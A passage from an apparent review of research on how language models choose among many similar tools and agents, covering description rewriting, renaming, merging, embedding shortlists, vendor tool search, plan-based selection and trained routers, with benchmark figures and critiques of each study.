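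Ghoshal and colleagues compared JTPRO with GEPA, which rewrites only the general instructions. They tested both on ToolACE, a set of tool-calling requests, with catalogues of about 500 and 1,000 tools. The figures are the share of requests for which the model chose the right tool.

| Model | Tools | Original text | GEPA | JTPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 63.8% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
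| GPT-4o mini | 1,000 | 61.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| o3-mini | 500 | 70.8% | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| o3-mini | 1,000 | 58.9% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 500 | 73.0% | 77.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1,000 | 67.7% | 75.1% | 78.7% |

JTPRO improved tool selection by 5 to 14 points, but GEPA achieved about half to nine tenths of that gain without changing any tool descriptions. The remaining difference is 1 to 5 points on a test of 121 requests, or roughly two to six requests. Better descriptions probably helped, but much of the improvement came from better general instructions.

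JTPRO changed only 55 of the 500 tool descriptions. Ghoshal and colleagues measured how alike the descriptions were within 37 groups of similar tools to see whether the tools had become easier to tell apart. In the group that changed most, the similarity score fell from 0.668 to 0.502.

Results differed on a synthetic set of 124 business tools with complicated parameters. The models already chose the right tool 86% to 94% of the time, and JTPRO changed that rate by at most 3 points in either direction. The share of fully correct calls rose much more, from 47% to 67% for GPT-4o mini with the most training examples, because the model filled in the arguments better.

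*Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors* (Li, You and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models as editors. Its system, VGCO, treats three kinds of text separately: the summary used to search for a tool, the description used to choose it, and the notes on its parameters. For example, if the model books a hotel when the user wanted a flight, the editor looks for wording that the two descriptions share, such as "reservation", and adds distinguishing cues and examples. VGCO keeps an edit only if the score rises.

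On the 100 most common tools in the xLAM dataset, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose the right tools 71.5% of the time with the original text and 77% to 84% of the time with the edited text, depending on which model did the editing. On BFCL, editing raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy from 69.1% to 96.9%. DRAFT, an earlier method that rewrites documentation by trying out the tools, reached 92.1%.

The large BFCL gain may not carry over to new requests. Li and colleagues kept the xLAM test requests away from the editor, but they describe using all four of their BFCL categories for both training and evaluation. Ghoshal and colleagues rejected BFCL because each request comes with its own tools, and the same tool name can have different parameters in different requests. An edit might therefore help only the request that prompted it. The smaller xLAM gain is a safer guide to what a company could gain by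 editing a fixed tool catalogue.

The editor's instructions also strongly affect tool selection. When Li and colleagues removed the examples of good and bad edits from those instructions, selection accuracy on BFCL reached only 74.9%, less than six points above the score with the original text.

Shortening tool descriptions does not necessarily make them more distinct. *EASYTOOL*, an earlier framework, turns long and uneven documentation into concise instructions in a common format. When Lee and colleagues tested it on MetaTool's similar-tool task, Llama 3.2 3B scored 45.3% with the EASYTOOL descriptions and 55.0% with the originals. EASYTOOL worked better with some Qwen models. One possible reason for the drop is that a summary keeps a tool's main function, which similar tools share, and leaves out the details that separate them.

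### Renaming the tools

Lee and colleagues' method, PA-Tool, renames tools without changing their descriptions. It prompts the model 32 times, with some randomness, to suggest a name that suits a tool's description. For each suggestion, it counts how many of the others differ by only a few letters, then picks the suggestion with the highest count. In one example, `DietTool` became `diet_insights`. PA-Tool renames parameters the same way.

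Lee and colleagues tested whether a model produces tight clusters of similar names when it has often seen such names in training. They trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool definitions and found that the clusters became tighter.

On MetaTool's similar-tool task, renaming the tools with PA-Tool raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 61.5% to 70.4% and Llama 3.2 3B's from 55.0% to 65.7%. Qwen2.5 3B gained only 1.3 points. Names chosen by two people with software engineering backgrounds did about as well for Llama 3.1 8B (69.3%), so much of the benefit may come from replacing bad names. Three software developers who compared the names without knowing their origin preferred PA-Tool's version in about half of cases and the original in about a tenth. Some of the original names were obscure. `Figlet`, for example, is a tool that converts text into lettering made of ordinary characters.

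Renaming mainly reduces invented names, which fits the theory. After the change, Llama 3.1 8B invented 80% fewer names, while functional confusion between related tools fell by only 24% and context errors by 19%.

An application can prevent invented names more directly than by renaming tools if it restricts the model's output to names on the list. On RoTBench, a test with 568 tools, this restriction raised Qwen2.5 7B's tool selection score from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% for renaming. Results on MetaTool were mixed, as one would expect if the remaining errors are confusions between real tools.

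Renaming also matters less for larger models. On the similar-tool task, GPT-4.1-mini gained 0.9 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.5. Renaming probably won't help current leading models much, unless the existing names are as opaque as `Figlet`.

A model that generates tool names from descriptions may suggest the same name for two tools if their descriptions are nearly the same. This happened to 4% to 6% of the names on RoTBench, and PA-Tool then gave one of the tools the model's next-best suggestion. The new names are unique, but they may not reflect how the tools differ. The descriptions of the two country tools, for example, left out that one of them is for investors, and no method could recover that fact from the descriptions alone.

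### Merging duplicates

If two tools do the same job, the simplest fix is to keep only one. *ToolScope* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) merges tools with overlapping names and descriptions, then automatically checks for bad merges and corrects them. A second component searches the reduced catalogue and shows the model only the most relevant tools. In tests with three models on three benchmarks, the paper reports gains in selection accuracy of 8.38% to 38.6%. These figures are for merging and search combined, so they do not isolate the effect of merging.

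Some of the gain from merging could also come from the scoring. Answer keys that list only one valid choice penalize calls to equivalent tools. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) traces this problem to catalogues assembled from independent sources. Merging two equivalent tools removes the penalty but doesn't change the result the user receives.

Tools that look like duplicates often differ in small but useful ways. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), which describes a system of agents for quantum chemistry and physics simulations, reports a merge that reduced 18 tools to 15. In the pairs it examined, each tool could do something the other could not. For example, one version of a calculation could include the effect of a solvent but lacked numerical options that the basic version had. The system therefore wrote new tools that combined the old ones' functions, and a separate agent checked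 each new tool before the originals were deleted.

Merging tools is not always possible because it requires changing the software as well as the text. Ghoshal and colleagues ruled it out for JTPRO because a company's tools and their interfaces are usually fixed once other systems depend on them. In the office example, `send_email` and `email_group` could become one tool that accepts either people or a group, but only if the same supplier controls both.

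### Whether these gains conflict with the attention result

On the same benchmark Chen used, Li and colleagues raised tool selection by almost 28 points by changing only the text about the tools. A gain that large is hard to explain if, as Chen argues, the failure lies at the readout and not in the "harness" (the prompt and its tool definitions).

The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the text. Chen moved and repeated the correct definition but did not alter its wording, so the model received no new information about when to use the tool. If Chen had done the same with `get_countries_list`, the definition would still not have mentioned investing. Similarly, the attention measurement shows that the model draws on a definition, but not whether the definition contains the fact the model needs.

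Clearer tool descriptions and names could even help at the readout. In Chen's account, the correct tool usually has a small lead in attention, and the last layers give that lead too little weight. A description that matches the request more closely might increase the lead. A more familiar name might also help, because Chen's scoring selects the most probable name, so an unusual one would start at a disadvantage even if the model attended to the right definition. Chen did find that names matter. Boosting attention to the correct tool's description but not its name fixed 44% of the failures and broke 39% of the correct choices.

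These explanations are plausible but untested, and the two studies differ in their models, requests and scoring. A direct test would be to rewrite the descriptions of the right tool and the tool chosen instead in each of Chen's 198 failures, then run the same models again. If most of the failures remained, the case for a fault at the readout would be much stronger. If clearer descriptions fixed most of them, the fault would lie in the prompt, even though the model was attending to the right part of it.

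## Large tool catalogues and shortlisting

Similar tools are hard to tell apart even in a short list, and a working assistant may have hundreds of tools. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) of Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, measured what happens as the list grows. They used the catalogue of a live workplace assistant, which has 584 tools across 110 agents. Some agents have a single purpose, such as weather forecasts, while the Jira agent has more than 20 tools for managing projects. The catalogue overlaps heavily because it includes several email programs, project trackers and writing aids.

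In their main test, Gillespie and Perry gave three models 4,105 requests written by GPT-4o and scored the tools that each model chose in a single step. The models chose from catalogues of 10 to 110 agents, which always included a general assistant, a knowledge search agent and a web search agent. Some requests named the tool ("send a Gmail"), and others only described the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"). Each request had a target tool and a list of acceptable alternatives.

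When the request named the tool, F1 (the measure that combines precision and recall) stayed above 90% at every size. On the other requests, it fell steeply for all three models.

| Model | 51 tools | 230 tools | 584 tools | 584 tools, with a shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.2% | 51.3% | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7% | 55.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 64.4% | 45.9% | 55.9% |

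With the larger catalogue, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 55% to 37%, while its precision fell only from 68% to 60%. The larger size therefore led it to miss valid tools more than to choose invalid ones.

Gillespie and Perry repeated the test with 1,435 real requests to the assistant, none of which named a tool. Three trained linguists judged which tools were valid for each request, starting from five candidates that GPT-5.4 had proposed. With the full list of 584 tools, F1 was 28% for GPT-5.4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.1. A shortlist raised all three scores to between 44% and 46%. Real requests are harder partly because people misspell words, write fragments and leave their aim unclear.

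### Retrieval and confusion

A model with a large catalogue can fail because it doesn't find the right tool, or because it finds the tool but chooses another. To separate the two, Gillespie and Perry built an artificial shortlist of 20 tools, made up of every valid tool for the request plus random others. A real search could not guarantee that every valid tool is included, because it would have to know in advance which tools are valid. The figures below are GPT-5.4's F1 on requests that do not name the tool.

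| What the model receives | 51 tools | 584 tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole catalogue | 58.2% | 42.1% | −16.1 |
| A shortlist from a real search | 64.7% | 52.5% | −12.2 |
| A shortlist with all valid tools guaranteed | 79.0% | 68.8% | −10.2 |

With 584 tools, the guaranteed shortlist, which includes every valid tool, scores 68.8, while the real shortlist scores 52.5. Gillespie and Perry call this 16.3-point difference the retrieval gap, which better search could close. The guaranteed shortlist's score also falls by 10.2 points, from 79.0 to 68.8, as the catalogue grows. They call this drop the confusion gap because search errors cannot explain it.

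They also attribute most of the loss from scaling to the retrieval gap, but the table does not support that. Of the 16.1 points that GPT-5.4 loses with the whole catalogue, 10.2 are also lost even with perfect retrieval. The retrieval gap was already 79.0 − 64.7 = 14.3 points at 51 tools, so it grew by only two points. Better search would raise the score at every catalogue size but do less to stop the decline.

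Some of the decline comes from the scoring. The average number of valid tools per request doubles from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grows. F1 counts every valid tool as required, so choosing one suitable tool earns less credit in a large catalogue.

Gillespie and Perry acknowledge this effect and point out that extra valid tools cannot lower precision. Precision fell by eight points with the whole catalogue, so that part of the loss is real confusion. But with the real shortlist, precision barely changed, from 73.7% for 51 tools to 72.5% for 584. A simpler measure is the share of requests for which the model chose at least one valid tool. At 584 tools, this was 69% with the whole catalogue and 80% with the shortlist. On the real requests, it was 60% with the shortlist.

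The 16-point retrieval gap is probably too large as well. The guaranteed shortlist put the valid tools first, and models tend to pick tools near the top of a list. Shuffling the order lowered the score by about four points with the guaranteed shortlist and about two with the real one. The random tools that filled the rest of the guaranteed shortlist were also easier to reject than the close alternatives that a real search returns.

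### How the search works

The real shortlist came from an embedding search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an embedding model computes it so that texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers. The application first computes an embedding for each tool from its name and description and stores the results. When a request arrives, the application computes its embedding in the same way and compares it with each stored one, usually by cosine similarity. For a request embedding $q$ and a tool embedding $t$, this is

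$$\cos(q, t) = \frac{q \cdot t}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The application ranks the tools by this score and copies the definitions of the top 20 into the model's context. The model then chooses from those as usual. Gillespie and Perry found that F1 stopped rising at about ten shortlisted tools and that shortlisting 20 worked as well as shortlisting 50. They then compared the method with several alternatives, again using GPT-5.4 and 584 tools.

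| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Embedding search for 20 tools | 52.5% |
| OpenAI's tool search | 50.3% |
| Embedding search for five agents, with all their tools | 49.1% |
| Hierarchical routing | 47.9% |
| No search, whole catalogue | 42.1% |
| Keyword search for 20 tools | 32.8% |

Keyword search with BM25 did worse than no search. BM25 scores a tool by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. In the office example, it would put the calendar agent first because that agent's description shares the most words with the request. Descriptions of workplace tools use much the same vocabulary, so shared words are a poor guide to the right tool.

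That weakness depends on the catalogue. In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026) tested an Amazon system that searches for 15 candidates and then has a small language model rank them. On a public catalogue of 7,278 tools, it put a correct tool first for 38.8% of requests with keyword search and 39.7% with embeddings. A specialized search model is not necessarily better either. One trained on 200,000 tool-retrieval examples reached an F1 of 48.7% on Gillespie and Perry's catalogue, four points below the general embedding model, perhaps because its training examples came from a different kind of tool.

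Hierarchical routing narrows the choice in stages. In Gillespie and Perry's version, the model first selects agents, then a tool from those agents. AnyTool, an earlier system, has three levels. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) describes the model as picking up to three categories, then up to six tools in each category, then up to 15 functions in each tool. The lists stay short, but after a mistake at the first level, the right tool is unavailable at every later level. In Gillespie and Perry's version, GPT-5.4 selected only 1.2 agents on average, although its instructions encouraged it to include more, and the selection included a suitable agent 83% of the time. AnyTool reduces this risk by going back through the levels once after the model has reviewed its result.

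### General-purpose agents and specific requests

When GPT-5.4 was shown all 584 tools, 19% of the tools it chose belonged to general-purpose agents even though the request called for something more specific. Gillespie and Perry call this catch-all absorption, and it was the most common type of error. A general assistant is never an obviously wrong choice. To choose `email_group` in the office example, the model would have to find it among hundreds of tools and recognize that it fits better.

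A shortlist cut the share of choices that wrongly went to the general agent instead of a specialist to 4%. A broad description is seldom the closest match to a specific request, so the general agent probably ranks below the specialists and often drops off the list. The share of correct choices rose from 61% to 75%. Choices from the wrong field, such as a project tool for an email request, rose from 14% to 17%, and confusion between similar tools in the right field stayed at about 3%.

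The same error occurs between tools. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on customer-service tasks with 128 tools, including a broad one called `get_order_details`. On steps where the correct tool was one of five narrower ones, such as `add_gift_message`, the model called `get_order_details` 36% of the time. A shortlist based on earlier successful conversations cut this to 16%.

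If shortlisting works mainly by removing general agents, it should help less when the general agent is the right choice. A result from Gillespie and Perry fits this idea. On 731 requests whose target tools were in the catalogue at every size, shortlisting raised F1 by 3.1 points at 584 tools, compared with 10.4 points on all requests. The three general agents were in every catalogue, so requests meant for them probably make up a larger share of the 731 than of all requests. Gillespie and Perry do not test this explanation, but the difference suggests that the average gain predicts the gain for any particular group of requests poorly.

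### From RAG-MCP to built-in tool search

Shortlisting comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches before it answers. Gan and Sun applied this to tool catalogues in 2025 with RAG-MCP. As *MCP-Zero* (2025) describes it, RAG-MCP compares the request with each server's documentation and loads all the tools from the most similar server. This works when one server can handle the request, but a task that needs both email and a calendar from separate suppliers would lack one of them. MCP-Zero has the model describe the tool it needs. Kher and colleagues note that such a description is worded more like tool definitions than the user's request is.

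The main model suppliers now offer this as tool search. In Anthropic's version, the developer marks most tools as deferred, and the model starts with a search tool and a few common tools. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the model writes either a text pattern or a plain-language query for BM25, and Anthropic's software compares it with the names, descriptions and arguments of up to 10,000 deferred tools. By default, the search returns up to five matches. The software adds their full definitions to the context, and the model can call them for the rest of the conversation.

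OpenAI's version works best with tools grouped into namespaces, and OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends keeping each namespace to fewer than ten functions. The model first sees only the name and description of each namespace, then loads the ones it needs, much as in hierarchical routing. Developers can also defer functions individually, but then the model still sees every function's name and description, and only the parameters stay out of the context. This saves tokens but doesn't reduce the number of tools the model has to choose between.

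Gillespie and Perry found that OpenAI's tool search lowered F1 by 6.3 points with 10 agents, where choosing a group first was unnecessary, and raised it by seven to nine points with 30 or more. The suppliers' own results are mostly better. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reports that tool search raised Claude Opus 4's score on internal tests with large MCP catalogues from 49% to 74%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. VentureBeat reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with 36 servers connected, tool search used 47% fewer tokens and left accuracy unchanged.

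Arcade, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, reported that when it tried Anthropic's search on about 4,000 tools, the search found the right tool only about 60% of the time. A query to "send an email" failed to find `Gmail_SendEmail`. Anthropic lets developers replace the built-in search with their own, and some have done so.

In November 2025, GitHub reported that when its programming assistant, Copilot, used embedding search, the right tool was already visible 94.5% of the time when the model needed it, compared with 87.5% when a language model selected the tools and 69.0% with a fixed list. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) describes later experiments with users. OpenAI's tool search cut the median user's tokens per session by 9% with GPT-5.4 and 11% with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's cut them by 18%. Copilot then replaced Anthropic's word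 matching with its own embedding search, after which the rate of user errors with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 4%. The token savings are much smaller than 47%, but they come from ordinary use, in which many people have few servers connected.

The gain in accuracy may be shrinking as models improve. Tool search added 25 points for Claude Opus 4 but less than nine for Opus 4.5, which was already much better with the full list. But GPT-5.4 still gained ten points on Gillespie and Perry's catalogue of heavily overlapping tools. Studies of tool selection have lagged behind the newest models. Kher and colleagues, for example, writing in October 2026, also tested GPT-5.4, along with Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3. Anthropic's current documentation covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and still warns that selection gets worse beyond 30 to 50 tools, but it gives no figures for individual models. The reduction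 in token use should last, because it does not depend on how well the model chooses.

### Tasks with several steps

A search based on the request works best when the request resembles the description of the right tool. In a longer task, the next step may require a tool whose description doesn't resemble the request. For example, a customer may ask to change an order without asking the assistant to look up their account, although the assistant has to do that first.

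Kher and colleagues measured this problem on their 128 customer-service tools. At each step, GPT-5.4 chose the right tool 57.2% of the time when it was shown all 128. When it was shown only the five tools whose descriptions best matched the conversation, it was right 27.7% of the time, and with 30 tools it was right 50.0% of the time. Embedding search helped with Gillespie and Perry's single choices, but it substantially reduced accuracy here.

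TRACER shortlists tools using records of earlier successful conversations. It finds points where the assistant had made the same sequence of calls since the user's last message, and lists the tools that came next. It ranks these tools by how often they came next and how closely the earlier conversations resemble the present one. With five tools from TRACER, GPT-5.4 was right 61.9% of the time and used 80% fewer input tokens.

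In that test, the software replaced each wrong call with the correct one before the next step. When GPT-5.4 had to continue from its own mistakes, the advantage almost disappeared. The model completed 58.3% of the requests with 30 tools from TRACER and 58.2% with all 128, and it did worse with TRACER in most other settings. One wrong call can produce a sequence that is not in the records, and TRACER then falls back on the plain search that performed badly. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, still gained about 14 to 15 points. TRACER also needs a stock of successful conversations, which a new system does not have.

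Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, replace similarity with a plan. Each tool has a list of the facts it requires (its preconditions) and a list of the facts it produces (its effects). If $s$ is the set of facts known so far, tool $i$ can run only if its requirements $R_i$ are all in $s$, and running it adds its effects $E_i$:

$$R_i \subseteq s, \qquad s \rightarrow s \cup E_i$$

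A program searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal. It shows the model only the first tool and repeats the search after each call. For example, a user might ask to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m. `update_event` needs the event's identifier, which is not yet known, but `search_events` can provide it. The program therefore shows the model only `search_events` at the first step and only `update_event` at the second. It never shows `delete_event`, which a search for calendar tools could easily have returned.

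Suresh Babu and Iyer tested six ways of selecting tools on 102 tasks with 100 invented tools and four models.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Best ten by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Best five by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| All that can run now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
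| The whole planned sequence | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool in the plan | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

Shortening the list was not enough by itself, since the models did worse with three of the short lists than with all 100 tools. One of those lists held only the tools that could run at that moment. It must have included the correct next tool, yet the models completed fewer tasks with it than with the full catalogue. Perhaps a model that cannot yet see `update_event` has less reason to begin with a search.

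The 99% barely measures how well the models choose, because when only one tool is visible, the planning program has already made the choice. Suresh Babu and Iyer also wrote the preconditions, effects and goal of each task themselves, and the tools returned fixed results. A company would have to write and maintain preconditions and effects for every tool and turn each request into a precise goal, which is difficult when the request is as ambiguous as the one in the office example. The method also helped weak models more than strong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools, so its main gain was using 93% fewer tokens.

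### Tools that the search leaves out

A model cannot call a tool that the search has left off the shortlist. In Gillespie and Perry's test with 584 tools, the shortlist contained no valid tool for 9% of requests. Shortlisting still reduced errors overall. GPT-5.4 chose no valid tool for 31% of requests with the whole catalogue, but for only about 20% with the shortlist. That 20% includes the 9% with no valid tool on the shortlist and roughly another 10% in which the model failed to choose a valid tool that was there. For some of the 9%, though, the model might have chosen correctly from the full catalogue.

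These failures can be hard to notice. In Anthropic's system, a search that matches nothing returns an empty list, not an error. A search that returns only unsuitable tools looks like a success. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) reports that when retrieval misses completely, the planning model uses wrong tools about 70% of the time. An assistant that cannot see `email_group` may therefore send the message some other way without telling the employee that anything was missing.

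One remedy is to let the model search again. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compares several methods with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. With 4,000 tools, a version trained to choose after a single retrieval scored an F1 of 0.55, and one trained to search repeatedly scored 0.70. All the methods did worse with 8,000 tools and worse again with 16,000. Another remedy is to keep some tools permanently in the model's context, as Anthropic recommends for the three to five most frequently used. This protects common requests but doesn't help with the rarely used tools that a search is most likely to miss.

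In very large catalogues, the search becomes the main source of error. In the Amazon study's catalogue of 7,278 tools, about 70% of failures happened because the right tool was not among the 15 candidates from the keyword search. When the right tool was among them, the ranking model put it first 70% to 87% of the time, whatever the size of the catalogue. Sorathiya and colleagues had an LLM write fuller tool descriptions in advance to make the search easier. When the original entry was only a name, this added 26 points in a test with 1,000 tools, but it did not help with public catalogues that already had good descriptions.

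Searching also takes time. Gillespie and Perry report that an embedding search adds about 50 milliseconds if the application calls an outside service and about 2 if the search runs locally. Tool search takes longer because the model has to write a query and read the results before it can call the tool it needs. GitHub found that when Copilot arranged its tools in groups, the model often opened several wrong groups before the right one, and each attempt added another round trip.

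For a small catalogue, the search may not be worth these drawbacks. Sorathiya and colleagues increased a catalogue from 10 tools to 7,278 and found that a small Amazon model, Nova Micro, did better with the full list up to about 500 tools and better with a search beyond that. At 7,278 tools, the model's first choice was correct for 12% of requests with the full list and 39% with the search. That difference overstates the benefit of the search, because the full list no longer fitted into the space allowed and the software had cut off 4,023 tools in alphabetical order. The difference in price is more reliable. The full list cost $4.48 per 1,000 requests and the search cost about $0.07.

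Other estimates of the threshold are much lower. Anthropic suggests tool search from as few as ten tools, and Gillespie and Perry consider an embedding search worthwhile beyond about 180. The right threshold depends on the model, the length of the tool definitions and how much the tools overlap, so a company would have to find its own threshold by running the same requests with and without the search.

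## How work reaches the wrong agent

An agent is harder to choose than a function that does one thing because it can combine several tools, its results vary, and its description covers only part of what it can do. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli et al., 2026) gives the example of JAVA Code Guide, an agent from OpenAI's GPT Store described as "A JAVA development assistant focusing on coding standards and quality." Its suggested requests include improving a MySQL query, and it can also browse the web and generate images. An orchestrator that reads only the description has little reason to send this agent a database question and cannot tell how good the answer would be.

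### Descriptions compared with performance

AgentSearchBench tests how well descriptions predict what agents can do. It contains 9,759 real agents from the GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and Agent.ai. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write 2,952 concrete tasks based on the agents' documentation. Of these, 500 need more than one agent. For each task, they ran the 20 agents that a combined keyword and embedding search ranked highest. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an agent counted as suitable if its answer scored 4 or 5. Three human annotators checked 500 runs, and the model's verdicts matched theirs about 97% of the time.

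The benchmark also has 259 broad requests, such as one to monitor and compare news sources. Nobody can run an agent on a request that vague, so each one has about ten concrete tasks attached. If $S$ is that set of tasks and $y(a, q)$ is agent $a$'s score on task $q$, the agent's relevance is the share of the tasks that it completes well:

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y(a, q) \ge 4\,\right]$$

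An embedding search using the model BGE-Large and the agents' full documentation ranked a suitable agent first for 37% of the single-agent tasks and placed one in its top 20 for 88%. For tasks that need several agents, the top 20 covered every part only 23% of the time. For the broad requests, this fell to 2%, which looks worse than it is because a search succeeds on a broad request only if it finds a suitable agent for every attached task.

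These results probably overstate how well description matching works, since the tasks came from the agents' own documentation. On 200 questions from two outside benchmarks, the first choice was suitable at most 27% of the time, although some of those questions may have had no suitable agent. The benchmark also misses capable agents with unhelpful descriptions, because Wu and colleagues generally did not run agents ranked outside the top 20 for a task and counted them as unsuitable.

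In a second test, ranking models received the 20 most suitable agents and put them in order. The score was NDCG, which compares a ranking with the best possible order of the same items and gives more weight to the top places:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

Here $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the item in place $i$, and IDCG is the DCG of the ideal order. For the top five places on concrete tasks, a random order scored 51 out of 100 and the best ranker, GPT-5.2, scored 65. On broad requests, a random order scored 48 and GPT-5.2 again scored 65. By reading the descriptions, GPT-5.2 therefore closed only about 30% of the gap between a random order and a perfect one.

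An obvious remedy is to test the agents before choosing one. Wu and colleagues had a language model write short test requests, ran the candidates on them and gave the rankers the responses as extra evidence. On 100 broad requests, the top-five score rose by 0.2 to 1.0 points for three rankers and fell by 1.7 points for GPT-5.2. These numbers do not support the abstract's description of the improvement as substantial. Trials helped most when the agents' answers differed in quality, as expected, since a test that every candidate passes cannot separate them. The paper does not report what the trials cost.

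### Asking agents before choosing

An orchestrator can also question the candidate agents about the task. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight live A2A agents in four pairs with overlapping abilities. The system first searched the agent cards, then questioned the highest-ranked candidates to check whether their abilities matched the request. The test used 24 ambiguous requests, such as one for an agent that diagnoses crashes occurring only under concurrent load. Several debugging agents could plausibly take that request, but the answer key lists only the one that specifically covers concurrency faults.

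Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration*, have each agent check its private documents instead. Their method, from September 2025, works in stages:

1. The orchestrator looks for a similar past request in a cache and, if it finds one, reuses the earlier choice.
2. Otherwise, a language model reads the agents' descriptions and rates its confidence in each agent. If the highest rating passes a threshold, the request goes straight to that agent.
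3. If no rating passes, the orchestrator sends the request to all the agents at once. Each searches its own documents and replies only that it can help, can partly help or cannot help, so the documents stay private.
4. If one agent can help, it gets the task. If several can, the system may ask the user to choose.

Trombino and colleagues tested the method on 140 questions with seven agents for company departments such as HR, legal and IT. With the cache off, they compared short, generic agent descriptions of about 120 characters with detailed ones of about 1,000 characters that summarized each agent's documents.

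| Test | How the system chose | Right agent chosen first | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHub | Search of agent cards | 83.3% | 0.6 s |
| AgentHub | Search and interviews | 73.6% | 101 s |
| Seven departments | Short descriptions | 43.6% | 0.8 s |
| Seven departments | Short descriptions and document checks | 87.1% | 4.1 s |
| Seven departments | Detailed descriptions | 68.6% | 0.7 s |
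| Seven departments | Detailed descriptions and document checks | 95.0% | 4.1 s |

The interviews made the first choice less accurate, though with only 24 requests the drop amounts to two or three requests. They slightly raised the share of requests for which the right agent was among the top three, from 95.8% to 98.6%. They also took almost 180 times as long as the search alone. Pautsch and colleagues present the interviews as a way to gather evidence about agents, not to improve the ranking.

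With short descriptions, document checks roughly doubled accuracy but also more than doubled the number of input tokens. Short descriptions with checks still led to better choices than detailed descriptions without checks, and used fewer input tokens (about 240,000 against 309,000). The checks add a few seconds per request, which a company might reasonably accept if it finds it hard to keep its agents' descriptions up to date.

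The opposite results may be partly due to the kind of evidence used. An agent can overstate its abilities in an interview, as an agent card can, and Pautsch and colleagues observed this weakness. A document search leaves less room for exaggeration, though Trombino and colleagues assume that agents report the result honestly.

AgentHub's answer key reflects what each agent was meant to do, so choosing a different agent would count as an error even if an interview revealed that it did the job better. In the seven-department test, each question had exactly one right agent, whose documents contained the answer, so searching the documents came close to looking up the answer key. Real departments have overlapping policies, so several agents would more often reply that they can help.

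### Using history and past results

The right agent for the next step often depends on what has already happened. If a search has just failed, for example, the orchestrator should probably try something else. In *ACE-Router*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose from a list of candidates using both the latest message and the conversation so far.

The dataset started with 627 MCP tools, and a language model invented variants that raised the total to 2,005. GPT-4o then wrote conversations in which an assistant used related tools. Each call in a conversation became a training example, with the earlier messages as the history and the tool called as the correct answer. This produced 15,092 examples without running any real tools.

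| Router | MCP-Universe | MCP-Mark (easy tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 46.1% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.8% | 46% |
| ACE-Router | 53.4% | 60% |
| ACE-Router, trained without history | 48% | 52% |
| ACE-Router, trained without the invented tools | 47.1% | 44% |

The scores are accuracies on two benchmarks of MCP tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did the work after each routing choice. Training without history lowered both scores, but training without the invented tools lowered them more. Practice at telling near-duplicates apart therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as history.

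Conversation history does not help every kind of router. When Yao and colleagues added it to the text used for an embedding search, accuracy on MCP-Universe rose from 40.7% to 43.6% with one embedding model and fell from 41.0% to 35.2% with another. A single embedding has to represent the whole conversation, which can obscure the detail that matters for the next step.

ACE-Router also chose the right agent 91.6% of the time in a test of agent routing, although it was trained on tool calls. The test had only 156 examples, which Yao and colleagues generated with much the same procedure as the training data. The result is weak evidence of how well ACE-Router would route among agents with vague or inaccurate cards.

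A router can also learn from the results that agents return. Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, did this for 11 search agents that cover subjects such as finance, patents and genomics. Most of the researchers work at Valyu AI. They first trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 56,000 labelled queries. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model chooses agents, receives a reward for each choice and adjusts to earn more. The reward combines two scores:

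$$R = \lambda_{\text{src}} R_{\text{src}} + \lambda_{\text{con}} R_{\text{con}}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{src}} + \lambda_{\text{con}} = 1$$

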